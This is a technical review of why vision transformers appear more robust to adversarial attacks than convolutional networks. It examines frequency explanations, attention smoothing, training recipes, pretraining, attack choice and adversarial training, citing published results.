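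## The case that convolutional networks depend on fragile high-frequency detail

According to the frequency explanation, convolutional networks classify partly by fine detail that correlates with the labels, an attacker can alter that detail with changes too small to see, and transformers use less of it. Several papers propose that transformers use less of it because attention filters out high frequencies. The measurements are stronger evidence for the frequency explanation than this theory is.

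### Fine detail that predicts the label

Training lowers the loss through any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examines this possibility by splitting each image into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. The low-frequency part contains the waves within a radius r of the centre of the image's Fourier transform, and the high-frequency part contains the rest. Transforming both parts back gives two images that add up to the original.

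The paper argues that convolutional networks exploit the high-frequency part of images, which would help explain why they generalize to new images in ways that seem unintuitive to people. In Shao and colleagues' summary, these networks can pick up patterns that people barely perceive but that correlate with the labels, which creates a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On this view, the network is right to use fine detail, because it helps with ordinary photographs.

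High-frequency detail may be fragile because small changes to pixels can erase it when its contrast is low. Suppose a texture makes neighbouring pixels alternate between 0.502 and 0.498 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.002 can flatten the texture, and one who can change each pixel by up to 0.004 can reverse it. Flattening the contrast between a bright sky at 0.8 and dark ground at 0.2 takes a change of 0.3 to every pixel.

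High frequency and fragility are separate properties. A feature is fragile when an attacker can change it by more than it differs between classes. Fine detail in photographs is likely to be fragile because it usually has low contrast, but a network's use of low-frequency features can be fragile too. In the white-dot example of Singla and colleagues, the attack succeeded by changing only the average brightness, the lowest frequency in an image, by a minute amount.

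### Attention as a low-pass filter

Self-attention averages the tokens' value vectors, and averaging tends to reduce differences. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, turned this observation into a theorem. They treat one entry of the token vectors as a signal z with n values, one per token. The DC component of z is its mean, repeated n times, and they call everything else the high-frequency component, HC. An operation f is a low-pass filter in their sense if repeating it makes the second vanish relative to the first:

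‖HC[fᵗ(z)]‖ / ‖DC[fᵗ(z)]‖ → 0 as t → ∞.

A transformer with only two tokens shows how this works. Let the attention matrix A have rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). If both tokens have value 5, both averages are 5, so a constant signal passes through unchanged. If the tokens have values a and b, the new values are 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.4a + 0.6b, and their difference is 0.3(a − b). Values of 1 and 0 become 0.7 and 0.4, then 0.61 and 0.52, then about 0.58 and 0.56. Twelve applications, one for each layer of ViT-B/16, would leave about half a millionth of the original difference.

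The general proof is similar. The softmax makes every entry of A positive and every row add up to one, so A leaves constant signals unchanged and has the eigenvalue 1. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem for positive matrices, all other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value (in the example, the other eigenvalue is 0.3). Applying A repeatedly therefore shrinks every part of the signal except a constant. This is true for any queries and keys. It also holds for a product of different attention matrices, since the product has positive entries and rows that add up to one.

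(Strictly, the theorem needs a small exception. The matrix above turns the signal 3, −4 into 0.9, −1.2, so the mean shrinks exactly as fast as the difference and the ratio stays the same. Only multiples of this one signal behave that way here.)

In this theorem, "high-frequency" covers any variation across the image, even brightness that rises slowly from left to right. The theorem doesn't imply that attention removes fine variation before coarse variation, and attention can do the reverse. For example, suppose there are four tokens in a row, and each gives a weight of 0.45 each to itself and the token two places away, and 0.05 to each of the other two. A single step keeps 80% of the finest possible alternation, 1, −1, 1, −1, but completely removes the coarse pattern 1, 1, −1, −1. This matrix satisfies the theorem, but it isn't a low-pass filter in the usual engineering sense.

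### Detail inside a patch

A more basic difficulty is that attention smooths differences between tokens, while the finest detail in an image lies inside the patches. ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into 14 patches in each direction, so the fastest alternation between tokens repeats every 32 pixels, or 7 times across the image, while the finest pixel pattern repeats every 2 pixels, or 112 times.

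A checkerboard of single pixels that covers the whole picture has the highest frequency an image can contain, but every 16 by 16 patch of it looks the same. Leaving position embeddings aside, every patch produces the same token. The signal is therefore constant across the tokens, and attention preserves constant signals. If the checkerboard covers only part of the picture, attention blurs the information about its location, but the averaged tokens can still encode its presence.

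The patch embedding is the first step that can remove detail inside a patch. Each patch contains 768 numbers, and each token in the base-sized transformer has 768 entries, so the embedding can preserve everything, but it can also discard a great deal. Weights that vary smoothly across the patch would average the checkerboard to zero, while weights that alternate from pixel to pixel would respond to it strongly. Training determines which kind the network learns. A transformer may well ignore fine detail, but the softmax theorem doesn't explain why.

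### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

A transformer also never applies attention repeatedly with no other operations in between. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) explains that a head multiplies the averaged tokens by learned value and projection weights, and that most architectures then add the original tokens back through a residual connection. If those weights leave the averaged tokens unchanged, adding a residual connection to the two-token example above doubles a constant signal and multiplies the difference between the tokens by 1.3. The difference grows, but relative to the constant signal it falls to 65% of what it was.

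The learned weights can reverse even this relative decline. If they multiply the attention output by v, a constant signal is multiplied by 1 + v and the difference between tokens by 1 + 0.3v. For v = −0.5 these factors are 0.5 and 0.85, so the layer as a whole makes the difference 1.7 times as large relative to the constant signal, although the attention matrix has not changed. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) treats attention as a low-pass filter but also reports that transformers are not inherently low-pass filters and that how much they smooth depends on the eigenvalues of their attention layers.

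Wang and colleagues were trying to explain why very deep transformers stop improving, and they did consider the rest of the network. For a single attention layer with value weights W_V, they prove the bound

‖HC[SA(X)]‖ ≤ √(n·e²ᵅ / (e²ᵅ + n − 1)) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖HC[X]‖,

where X holds the tokens, SA(X) is the layer's output and α is the largest absolute score that enters the softmax. The square root is never less than 1 and can approach √n, which is 14 for 196 tokens. The bound therefore guarantees that differences shrink only when the value weights are small enough to outweigh it. It is also loose. For the two-token matrix the square root is about 1.18, although the difference really shrinks to 0.3. Adding the residual connection raises the whole factor above 1 in every case, and an upper bound above 1 leaves open whether differences grow or shrink.

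They argue nonetheless that residual connections and feed-forward layers only slow the smoothing, because they amplify the mean and the differences equally. The case of v = −0.5 shows that a residual connection need not amplify them equally. A feed-forward layer need not either, since it applies a nonlinear step to each token separately. After two rounds of attention, the tokens in the example have the values 0.61 and 0.52. A unit that subtracts 0.55, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by 10 turns them into 0.6 and 0, nearly seven times as far apart.

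Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, took the Fourier transform of the feature maps between layers of trained networks and compared the strength of the highest frequency with that of the lowest. In a vision transformer, the attention layers almost always reduced the relative strength of the highest frequency, and the feed-forward layers increased it. Overall, the transformer tended to reduce it, while a ResNet amplified it. They therefore call attention a low-pass filter and convolution a high-pass filter. They found the same general pattern in two other transformer designs.

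So trained attention layers do smooth their input, although the theorem can't guarantee this for a whole layer, as Park and Kim acknowledge. In their measurements, however, attention strengthened the highest-frequency component in the early layers, which work on the least processed version of the picture. The measured frequencies also belong to the grid of features, so the highest one in the transformer is still an alternation between neighbouring patches. A ResNet's grid is much finer at first and becomes coarser with depth, so its highest frequency corresponds to a different scale in the picture at each stage.

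### Classifying filtered images

Tests of frequency reliance are more direct because they filter the images. Benz and colleagues tested the networks on the competition images after passing them through low-pass and high-pass filters of varying width. The convolutional networks lost accuracy faster than the transformers as the low-pass filter removed more fine detail, while the transformers lost accuracy fastest as the high-pass filter removed more of the broad structure.

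The most informative comparison is between ViT-L/16 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on a very large set of social media images. The ResNet was more accurate on unfiltered images (96.3% against 89.3%) and under mild low-pass filtering, but less accurate once the filter let through only the lowest frequencies. Higher accuracy on unfiltered images therefore doesn't explain the transformer's greater tolerance of blur, and a lack of training data is unlikely to explain the ResNet's decline.

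(One sentence in the paper says that convolutional networks lean towards "low-frequency features". This must be a slip, since the sentence contrasts them with transformers that rely on low frequencies, and the conclusion associates convolutional networks with high ones.)

Other groups found the same pattern. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that a base-sized vision transformer beats a ResNet on the low-frequency components of images but is worse at capturing the high-frequency ones. It suggests that stacked attention layers may be the cause and cites the softmax theorem as support, but that argument has the difficulties described above. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) concludes from low-pass filtering that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than vision transformers do.

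These experiments are good evidence that commonly used transformers rely less on fine detail than convolutional networks do. But filtered images look unlike ordinary training images, so accuracy can drop because the images are unfamiliar as well as because needed information is missing. The frequencies a network relies on can also differ from those where it is most sensitive to perturbations, so the explanation needs evidence about perturbations too.

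### Filtering the perturbation

Shao and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD against each network and filtered the resulting perturbation with the discrete cosine transform before adding it to the clean image. The transform has 224 by 224 coefficients. The low-pass mask kept a 32 by 32 square at the low-frequency end, and the high-pass mask kept a 192 by 192 square at the high-frequency end. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for the plain transformers and two ResNets. ResNet50-swsl is a ResNet50 pretrained on 940 million images.

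| Model | Clean | Low-pass, ε = 0.001 | Low-pass, ε = 0.01 | High-pass, ε = 0.001 | High-pass, ε = 0.01 | Unfiltered, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 70.8 | 40.4 | 55.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 71.9 | 55.8 | 66.3 | 33.4 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 47.5 | 55.1 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 75.0 | 59.0 | 47.7 | 3.3 | 28.2 |
| ResNet50-swsl | 81.2 | 78.2 | 71.6 | 45.3 | 2.2 | 24.7 |

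Under high-pass perturbations, the accuracy of ResNet50-32x4d falls from 47.7% to 3.3% as the perturbation budget ε grows from 0.001 to 0.01, while that of ViT-B/16 falls from 66.3% to 33.4%. Under low-pass perturbations, both lose about 16 points, and the ResNet stays slightly ahead throughout. At ε = 0.001, the transformer leads by about 21 points under the full attack and 19 under the high-pass attack, but trails by 3 under the low-pass attack. Nearly all of the gap between these two networks is in the high frequencies, as the explanation predicts. The result for ResNet50-swsl suggests that more pretraining does not remove the weakness.

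The transformers have no advantage in the low-pass columns, which also fits poorly with the theory that attention protects them by smoothing. Smoothing between tokens would help most directly against alternations between neighbouring patches. These repeat at most 7 times across the picture, so they all fall within the low-pass mask, which covers patterns that repeat up to about 15 times.

The low-pass mask keeps 1,024 coefficients, about 2% of the total, and the high-pass mask keeps 36,864, or 73%. If a perturbation had equal energy at every frequency, the high-pass version would retain 36 times as much of it. It is therefore unsurprising that the high-pass version does more damage to most networks, and comparing two networks under the same mask is safer than comparing two masks on the same network. ViT-L/16 loses about 25 points between the two budgets under either mask, which is more striking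 because the low-pass mask keeps so few coefficients.

Neither mask includes the remaining quarter of the coefficients. If the two squares sit in opposite corners of the transform, as their sizes suggest, these coefficients represent patterns that vary quickly in one direction and slowly in the other, including fine stripes that are exactly vertical or horizontal. They may matter more for transformers. At ε = 0.003, the unfiltered attack lowers ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy by about 74 points, and the two filtered versions lower it by 61 and 11, which nearly add up to the total. The unfiltered attack lowers ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 61 points, but the filtered versions lower it by only 23 and 11. Roughly half of the damage to the transformer therefore requires either the missing coefficients or several bands working together.

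Each network's perturbation is also computed from its own gradient, which complicates the comparison. If PGD puts less high-frequency energy into the transformer's perturbation, less remains after high-pass filtering, and the transformer looks more resistant to that band than it would if both networks received the same amount of high-frequency energy. A perturbation filtered after the attack is also weaker than one optimized within the band from the start.

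### Equal noise and transferred attacks

Random noise avoids the problem of unequal doses, since every network can receive the same kind. Park and Kim added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. The ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and the transformer to low-frequency noise. They had trained both networks from scratch with the same strong data augmentation, whereas Shao and colleagues compared public models that different teams had trained differently. The test's main weakness is that random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, which searches for the worst direction.

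Results on ordinary image corruptions fit this explanation less well. Benz and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-C, which contains images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise. ViT-B/16 classified 58.9% correctly and the heavily pretrained ResNet-50 52.0%, although their accuracy on clean images was almost equal. The transformers' advantage was larger under zoom blur and snow than under Gaussian noise. Lower reliance on fine detail would produce an advantage under blur. But a network that tolerates high-frequency perturbations should also do especially well against Gaussian noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies on average and so has most of its energy in the high ones, because there are more of them. This noise is far stronger than the adversarial perturbations, so sensitivity to one may differ from sensitivity to the other.

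Attacks that transfer from one network to another give indirect support. Benz and colleagues tested such attacks with changes of up to 16 brightness steps. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 17.7% of pictures, while those computed on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 31.7%. Both rates include pictures that the network misclassified before the attack. Shao and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry and explained it by frequency. They argued that perturbations against a convolutional network consist largely of fine patterns specific to that network, which a transformer ignores, while perturbations against a transformer have to use broader patterns that both architectures share. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit any other reason for transformers to be harder to fool.

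The pictures of learned features that Shao and colleagues present as further evidence are weak support. After the first block, the feature maps of the convolutional networks show clear edges and lines, and those of ViT-B/16 hardly do. But to get maps of equal size, Shao and colleagues gave the convolutional networks images of 224 by 224 pixels and the transformers images of 1,792 by 1,792. A patch 16 pixels wide in the enlarged image would be only 2 pixels wide in the smaller one. Enlarging an image spreads its edges over many pixels, so the transformer had much less fine detail to respond to.

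### Depth and the spectrum of small perturbations

If stacked attention layers protect a network by smoothing, deeper stacks should be more robust, but robustness did not rise steadily with depth in the three plain transformers that Shao and colleagues tested. The models with 8, 12 and 24 layers had robust accuracies of 40.4%, 33.4% and 47.5% under high-pass perturbations with ε = 0.01, and 55.4%, 48.9% and 55.1% under the full attack with ε = 0.001. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in width. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) similarly found that more attention blocks helped against attacks transferred from other networks but not against direct attacks on the network itself, which is where the robustness gap needs explaining.

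*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) challenges the premise that convolutional networks depend on high-frequency detail. Based on previous work, it assumes that they mainly use low-frequency features to tell classes apart. The experiment generated small perturbations with DeepFool, an attack that searches for a nearby point across the decision boundary, and took their discrete cosine transform. To fool the vision transformer, the perturbation had to affect almost the entire spectrum. This was less true for ResNet-50 and a convolutional network from the BiT family, whose perturbations were expected to centre on low frequencies.

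The result for the transformer agrees with the band-by-band losses above, where neither filtered perturbation did nearly as much damage as the full one. The result for ResNet-50 is harder to reconcile with a special weakness at high frequencies. The choice of attack may partly explain it. DeepFool keeps the perturbation small in the ℓ2 norm and can leave most pixels nearly unchanged. An ℓ∞ attack such as PGD moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far in each step as one with a large gradient. When those tiny gradients flip sign from one pixel to the next, the equal-sized steps add high-frequency content that the gradient barely contained. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) argues that the popular gradient attacks tend to perturb high frequencies, and that this may have biased the published comparisons against convolutional networks.

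## The case that training and evaluation produce the gap

The networks in the first comparisons differed in much more than architecture. The ViT-B/16 that Shao and colleagues attacked has 87 million weights and was pretrained on 14 million images. ResNet50-32x4d has 25 million weights and was trained only on the 1.28 million images of ordinary ImageNet. The public models also differed in optimizer, training length and data augmentation (random changes to the training images that make them harder to memorize). According to the third explanation, these differences and the choice of attack produce most of the gap, which leaves little for shift invariance or image frequency to explain.

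### Equal size and equal accuracy

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, called the earlier comparisons unfair and trained two more closely matched networks, ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, and DeiT-S, with about 22 million. DeiT is a family of vision transformers whose training recipe needs no data beyond ImageNet. They trained both networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs. On clean images, ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 76.8%.

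Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001, ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 17.8% and DeiT-S had 22.1%. The transformer's remaining lead of 4.3 points is about a sixth of the gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. It is probably not due to sampling error, since Bai and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images.

The two training recipes still differed. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and three strong augmentations: RandAugment, which distorts images at random; MixUp, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. The remaining 4.3 points could come from any of these differences or from the architecture.

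Bai and colleagues may also have shrunk the gap partly by weakening the transformer. They cut DeiT's usual 300 epochs to 100 and dropped three of its regularization techniques. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object that this makes DeiT underperform significantly. Shao and colleagues measured 30.2% accuracy for a publicly available DeiT-S under the same attack and budget, 17 points more than for ResNet50-32x4d. Their results are only roughly comparable with Bai and colleagues' because they used only 1,000 images and a different ResNet. But if the figures are comparable, about 8 of the 13 points by which the gap shrank come from a less robust transformer and 5 from a more robust ResNet.

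Bai and colleagues found cleaner evidence for the training explanation using a different kind of attack. The Texture Patch Attack pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the image and can change those pixels by any amount. Against this attack, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They then retrained ResNet-50 with DeiT's augmentations, without changing its architecture. CutMix alone raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%, so ResNet-50 went from 28 points behind DeiT-S to slightly ahead.

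CutMix helps against patch attacks because it trains a network on images with foreign rectangles pasted into them. Bai and colleagues do not report the same experiment for faint perturbations spread over the whole image, which are a different problem. The patch result shows that augmentation can produce a large difference that looks architectural, but it does not show that augmentation produced the gap under whole-image perturbations.

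### Equal pretraining

Extra data may have made the transformers robust in the early comparisons. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared vision transformers and ResNets pretrained on the same data, at three scales: ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-21K, and JFT-300M, which has 300 million images. They attacked 1,000 images with eight steps of PGD and a budget of one brightness level (1/255). The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the transformer first in each cell. The last number in a ResNet's name is the multiplier for the width of its layers.

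| Pair | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21K | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ResNet-101x1 | 14.3, 2.0 | 10.3, 10.5 | 5.4, 8.1 |
| ViT-B/32, ResNet-50x3 | 17.2, 4.8 | 15.9, 13.0 | 9.5, 13.4 |
| ViT-L/16, ResNet-101x3 | 13.0, 7.3 | 16.2, 14.4 | 19.7, 19.5 |
| ViT-L/32, ResNet-152x4 | 16.0, 10.5 | 24.7, 13.9 | 17.6, 17.9 |

The transformers' average lead is 9.0 points without extra data and 3.8 points with ImageNet-21K. With JFT-300M, the ResNets lead by 1.7 points. More pretraining data therefore shrinks the gap and then reverses it, the opposite of what we would expect if pretraining produced the transformers' lead. The gap closes mainly because pretraining makes the ResNets more robust. Both base-sized transformers lost robustness with more data, while the large ones gained some.

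The first row shows how an unequal comparison can mislead. A ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21K pretraining beats a ResNet-101x1 without it by 8 points. The two are level when both have the pretraining, and the transformer leads by 12 points when neither does. The unequal comparison therefore overstates the gap between pretrained models and understates the gap between models without pretraining.

These figures have two weaknesses. The paired models differ in size, from a ResNet with about half as many weights as its transformer (45 million against 86 million) to one with about three times as many (965 million against 307 million). The attack is also fairly weak. Each of its eight steps moves a pixel by an eighth of the budget, so a pixel changes by the full budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. AutoAttack would probably lower all the figures, though perhaps not equally.

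Shao and colleagues, by contrast, argued that pretraining could not explain the transformers' robustness, because convolutional networks pretrained on even larger datasets had gained no robustness. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001, ResNet50-swsl, pretrained on 940 million images, kept 8.1% accuracy, and a similar network pretrained on 100 million images kept 6.5%. Without pretraining, ResNet50-32x4d kept 13.2% and the smaller ResNet18 kept 14.3%.

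This reply is only partly right. The ImageNet-only column suggests that extra data is not the source of the transformers' lead. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that all four of their ResNets became more robust when pretrained on either of the larger datasets. The results probably disagree partly because the pretraining differed. Shao and colleagues compared two networks trained with semi-supervised methods, which use many images without reliable labels, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues used ResNets from the BiT family, which were pretrained on labelled images. The two studies also used different attacks. Pretraining procedures vary too much to support a general statement about their effect on robustness.

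### One architecture, three ways of training it

The networks Shao and colleagues tested include three base-sized vision transformers that have the same architecture, with 12 layers and 16-pixel patches, but were trained differently. The table compares them with ResNet50-32x4d at ε = 0.001.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet, strong augmentation | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 |
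| ViT-B/16 | Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | ImageNet, sharpness-aware minimization | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | ImageNet | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |

Under AutoAttack, the three transformers differ by up to 39 points, more than the 27 points between ViT-B/16 and the ResNet. The gap between the ResNet and a transformer is 7, 27 or 47 points, depending on the transformer. An explanation based on patches, pooling or attention predicts the same robustness for all three transformers unless it also explains how training changes the effect.

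Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method behind the most robust of them, looks for weights that keep the loss low even after a small harmful change to the weights themselves. Ordinary training minimizes L(w), the loss at the weights w. SAM instead minimizes

max L(w + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where ρ is a small fixed radius. In each step, the training program first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and then uses this gradient to update the original weights.

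Shao and colleagues point out that this resembles adversarial training, except that the attack changes the weights instead of the pixels. In the first layer, the two kinds of attack can have the same effect. If that layer multiplies the image x by a matrix W, a perturbation η of the image changes the result by Wη. Changing the weights by δ = Wηxᵀ/‖x‖² changes the result for that image by the same amount, because δx = Wη. A network that tolerates small changes to its weights must therefore also tolerate some small changes to its input.

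The increase from 39.8% to 59.8% does not isolate the effect of SAM, because the plain ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and the SAM version was not. The increase also does not necessarily count against an architectural explanation. Shao and colleagues' ImageNet comparison includes no convolutional network trained with SAM, and if SAM helps a ResNet just as much, the gap stays the same.

### The attack and the budget

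The same table shows how much the choice of attack matters. DeiT-B/16 leads the ResNet by 18 points under PGD but only 7 under AutoAttack. The stronger attack, AutoAttack, instead widens ViT-B/16's lead from 21 points to 27. With PGD alone, DeiT-B/16 and ViT-B/16 would appear about equally robust, but under AutoAttack DeiT-B/16 keeps only about half as much accuracy as ViT-B/16.

The weakest attack can reverse the ranking. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues replaced PGD with single-step FGSM, the ResNets beat the transformers in all eight pairs with extra pretraining data. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, ViT-L/32 is 11 points ahead of ResNet-152x4 under PGD but 6 points behind under FGSM. They suggest that a single gradient is more useful to the attacker against a transformer because the patch step coordinates the change across a whole patch, and that this advantage disappears once the attacker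 takes several steps.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) concluded that vision transformers offer no additional security over convolutional networks. Its ImageNet attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.062, which is about 16 brightness steps and 62 times the budget at which the gap is clearest. The PGD, Carlini and Wagner, and adaptive-step PGD attacks reduced all three transformers and all four convolutional networks to 0% accuracy.

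In practice, this means an attacker with that much freedom can defeat any of these networks. It doesn't show whether one network's decision boundary lies farther from the images than another's, because the attack reaches well past all of them. The networks did differ under FGSM and BPDA, an attack designed for networks with misleading gradients. A very large BiT network held up better under both, keeping 60.9% accuracy under FGSM, against 27.9% for ViT-L/16. But PGD fooled the BiT network on every image, so its lead reflects the weaker attacks' failure to find adversarial examples.

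One method of evaluation avoids the choice of attack altogether. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common label and the runner-up, and σ is the strength of the noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the majority label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, shares of 90% and 10% give a guaranteed radius of about 0.32.

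Shao and colleagues placed a trained denoiser in front of each network and measured the share of images they could certify as robust. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 44.8% for DeiT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet50, so the transformers' lead does not depend entirely on which attack a study uses. But the guarantee covers the whole combination of noise, denoiser and network, and the denoiser worked better with the transformers. At the same noise strength, ViT-S/16 reached 64.8% accuracy with the denoiser and ResNet50 reached 47.8%. Part of the certified lead must therefore come from how well the networks handle heavy random noise. The networks also kept their separate training recipes, so differences in training remain a possible cause.

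### Natural changes to images

Many papers on "robustness" test networks on unusual images that no attacker has altered, such as the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, the paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R, and the photographs of ImageNet-A, which a ResNet-50 misclassified. Robustness to these images and adversarial robustness respond differently to the same changes in training, so results on these collections may not carry over to the adversarial gap.

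In the first pair of models that Bhojanapalli and colleagues compare, more training data widens the transformer's lead on ImageNet-C but eliminates it under PGD. On ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-101x1 by 2 points when both are trained only on ImageNet, by 8 with ImageNet-21K and by 9 with JFT-300M. Under PGD, the transformer goes from 12 points ahead with ImageNet alone to 3 points behind with JFT-300M.

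Bai and colleagues similarly concluded that the transformer's architecture is responsible for its lead on unusual images, but denied that it is more robust to adversarial attacks. They tried different optimizers, learning-rate schedules and augmentations on ResNet-50. The combination that did best on unusual images raised its ImageNet-A score from 3.2% to 6.3%, but DeiT-S scored 12.2%. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also attributes DeiT-S's advantage over a modified ResNet to "its architecture design".

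Pinto and colleagues doubt that attention explains even that. They compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but omits attention, and ran no adversarial attacks. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and each kept its own training recipe. On ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt-B scored 52.6% and Swin-B, a transformer of nearly equal size that computes attention within small windows, scored 49.7%. On ImageNet-R, the scores were 62.5% and 59.6%. Across their other tests, which included recognizing unfamiliar kinds of object and judging when a prediction is likely to be wrong, they found no clear winner.

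They also tested whether attention stops a network from taking shortcuts. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, and either half was enough to determine the label. When they randomized the digit at test time, accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance level, for both convolutional networks and transformers. When they randomized the photograph, nearly all the models stayed close to 100%, which showed that both architectures had learned the digit, the simpler half, and ignored the photograph.

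ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so comparing its adversarial robustness with that of DeiT-S measures several years of changes in network design as well as the difference between convolution and attention.

### Under adversarial training

With standard training, both of Bai and colleagues' networks fell to 0% accuracy at 4/255, the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet defences. Adversarial training allows a meaningful comparison at that budget, and it also gives the clearest evidence on whether using the same training recipe for different architectures is fair. Shao and colleagues had used separately tuned public models, arguing that a single setting could favour some architectures.

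Bai and colleagues' experiments support the view that training contributes to the gap. Their default setup, which attacked the training images with a single step of PGD, worked for ResNet-50 but failed for DeiT-S, which kept only about 4% accuracy against five steps of PGD. The combination of strong augmentation and an attack made the images too hard to learn from. When they instead strengthened the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S's accuracy rose to about 44%.

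When trained with the ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S kept 31.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, about the same as ResNet-50's 32.3%. With its own recipe, DeiT-S kept 40.3%. ResNet-50 could not be trained with the transformer's recipe, because its training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with the strong augmentations. The result of using the same recipe for both networks therefore depends on which recipe is chosen, so a fair comparison has to tune each network separately, with similar effort.

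Changing ResNet-50's activation function finally closed the gap. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work that found ReLU's corner weakens adversarial training. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.41% to 35.51%, compared with 35.50% for DeiT-S.

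Bai and colleagues describe the switch to GELU as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network. The result is better evidence against the shift and frequency explanations than for the training explanation. The ResNet with GELU keeps its convolutions and pooling, so at this budget neither prevents it from matching a transformer's robustness.

The result may not carry over to standard training. Adversarial training pushes both networks away from features that an attacker can easily change, which are the features the frequency explanation is about, so it could remove both the original gap and its cause. GELU also does not seem to be enough without adversarial training. The small version of ConvNeXt uses GELU, but Shao and colleagues measured only 15.9% for it under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, slightly below the 16.7% for VGG16, a much older design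 with ReLU.

### A lead that depends on the recipe

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, showed that a poor training recipe can make a transformer seem less robust than it could be. They worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer that computes attention between token channels instead of between patches. With the heavy augmentation that transformers usually get, the small XCiT kept 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, nearly 7 points less than the GELU version of ResNet-50.

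Debenedetti and colleagues searched for a better recipe on 100 ImageNet classes, where training takes less compute, and tried all sixteen combinations of four strong augmentations. Training with none of the four tied for the highest robust accuracy, 3.84 points above the usual heavy mixture. In standard training, by contrast, transformers need strong augmentation to avoid memorizing their images. They think the attacks already make the training images hard enough. They also raised the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training and used a larger weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

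On the full ImageNet, the new recipe raised the small XCiT's robust accuracy by 13.1 points, moving it from behind ResNet-50 to about 6 points ahead, with no change to either architecture. Debenedetti and colleagues traced part of the improvement to the attacks used during training. Large-scale adversarial training can run only a few attack steps per image, and with the light recipe these short attacks produced stronger adversarial examples for the network to learn from.

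The best model trained with the light recipe kept 47.60% accuracy under attack, the highest figure at the time among the ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. This result does not settle which architecture is more robust, because the recipe also improved ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network than ResNet-50. A transformer's lead over ResNet-50 is therefore partly due to ResNet-50's older design. The first layer also affects robustness under adversarial training, and designers can change it in either kind of network.

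*Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) reports that transformers are often better at withstanding attacks not used in training, while convolutional networks tend to overfit to the particular attack they were trained on. The paper attributes the difference to sparse weights (many weights close to zero), which attention layers often produce. Its theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. A lower value should mean that results on new images are closer to results in training. This would be an architectural advantage, but with a different cause from shift invariance or frequency. The evidence for attention itself is also mixed, since CoAtNet, one of the two examples the paper names, combines attention with convolution.

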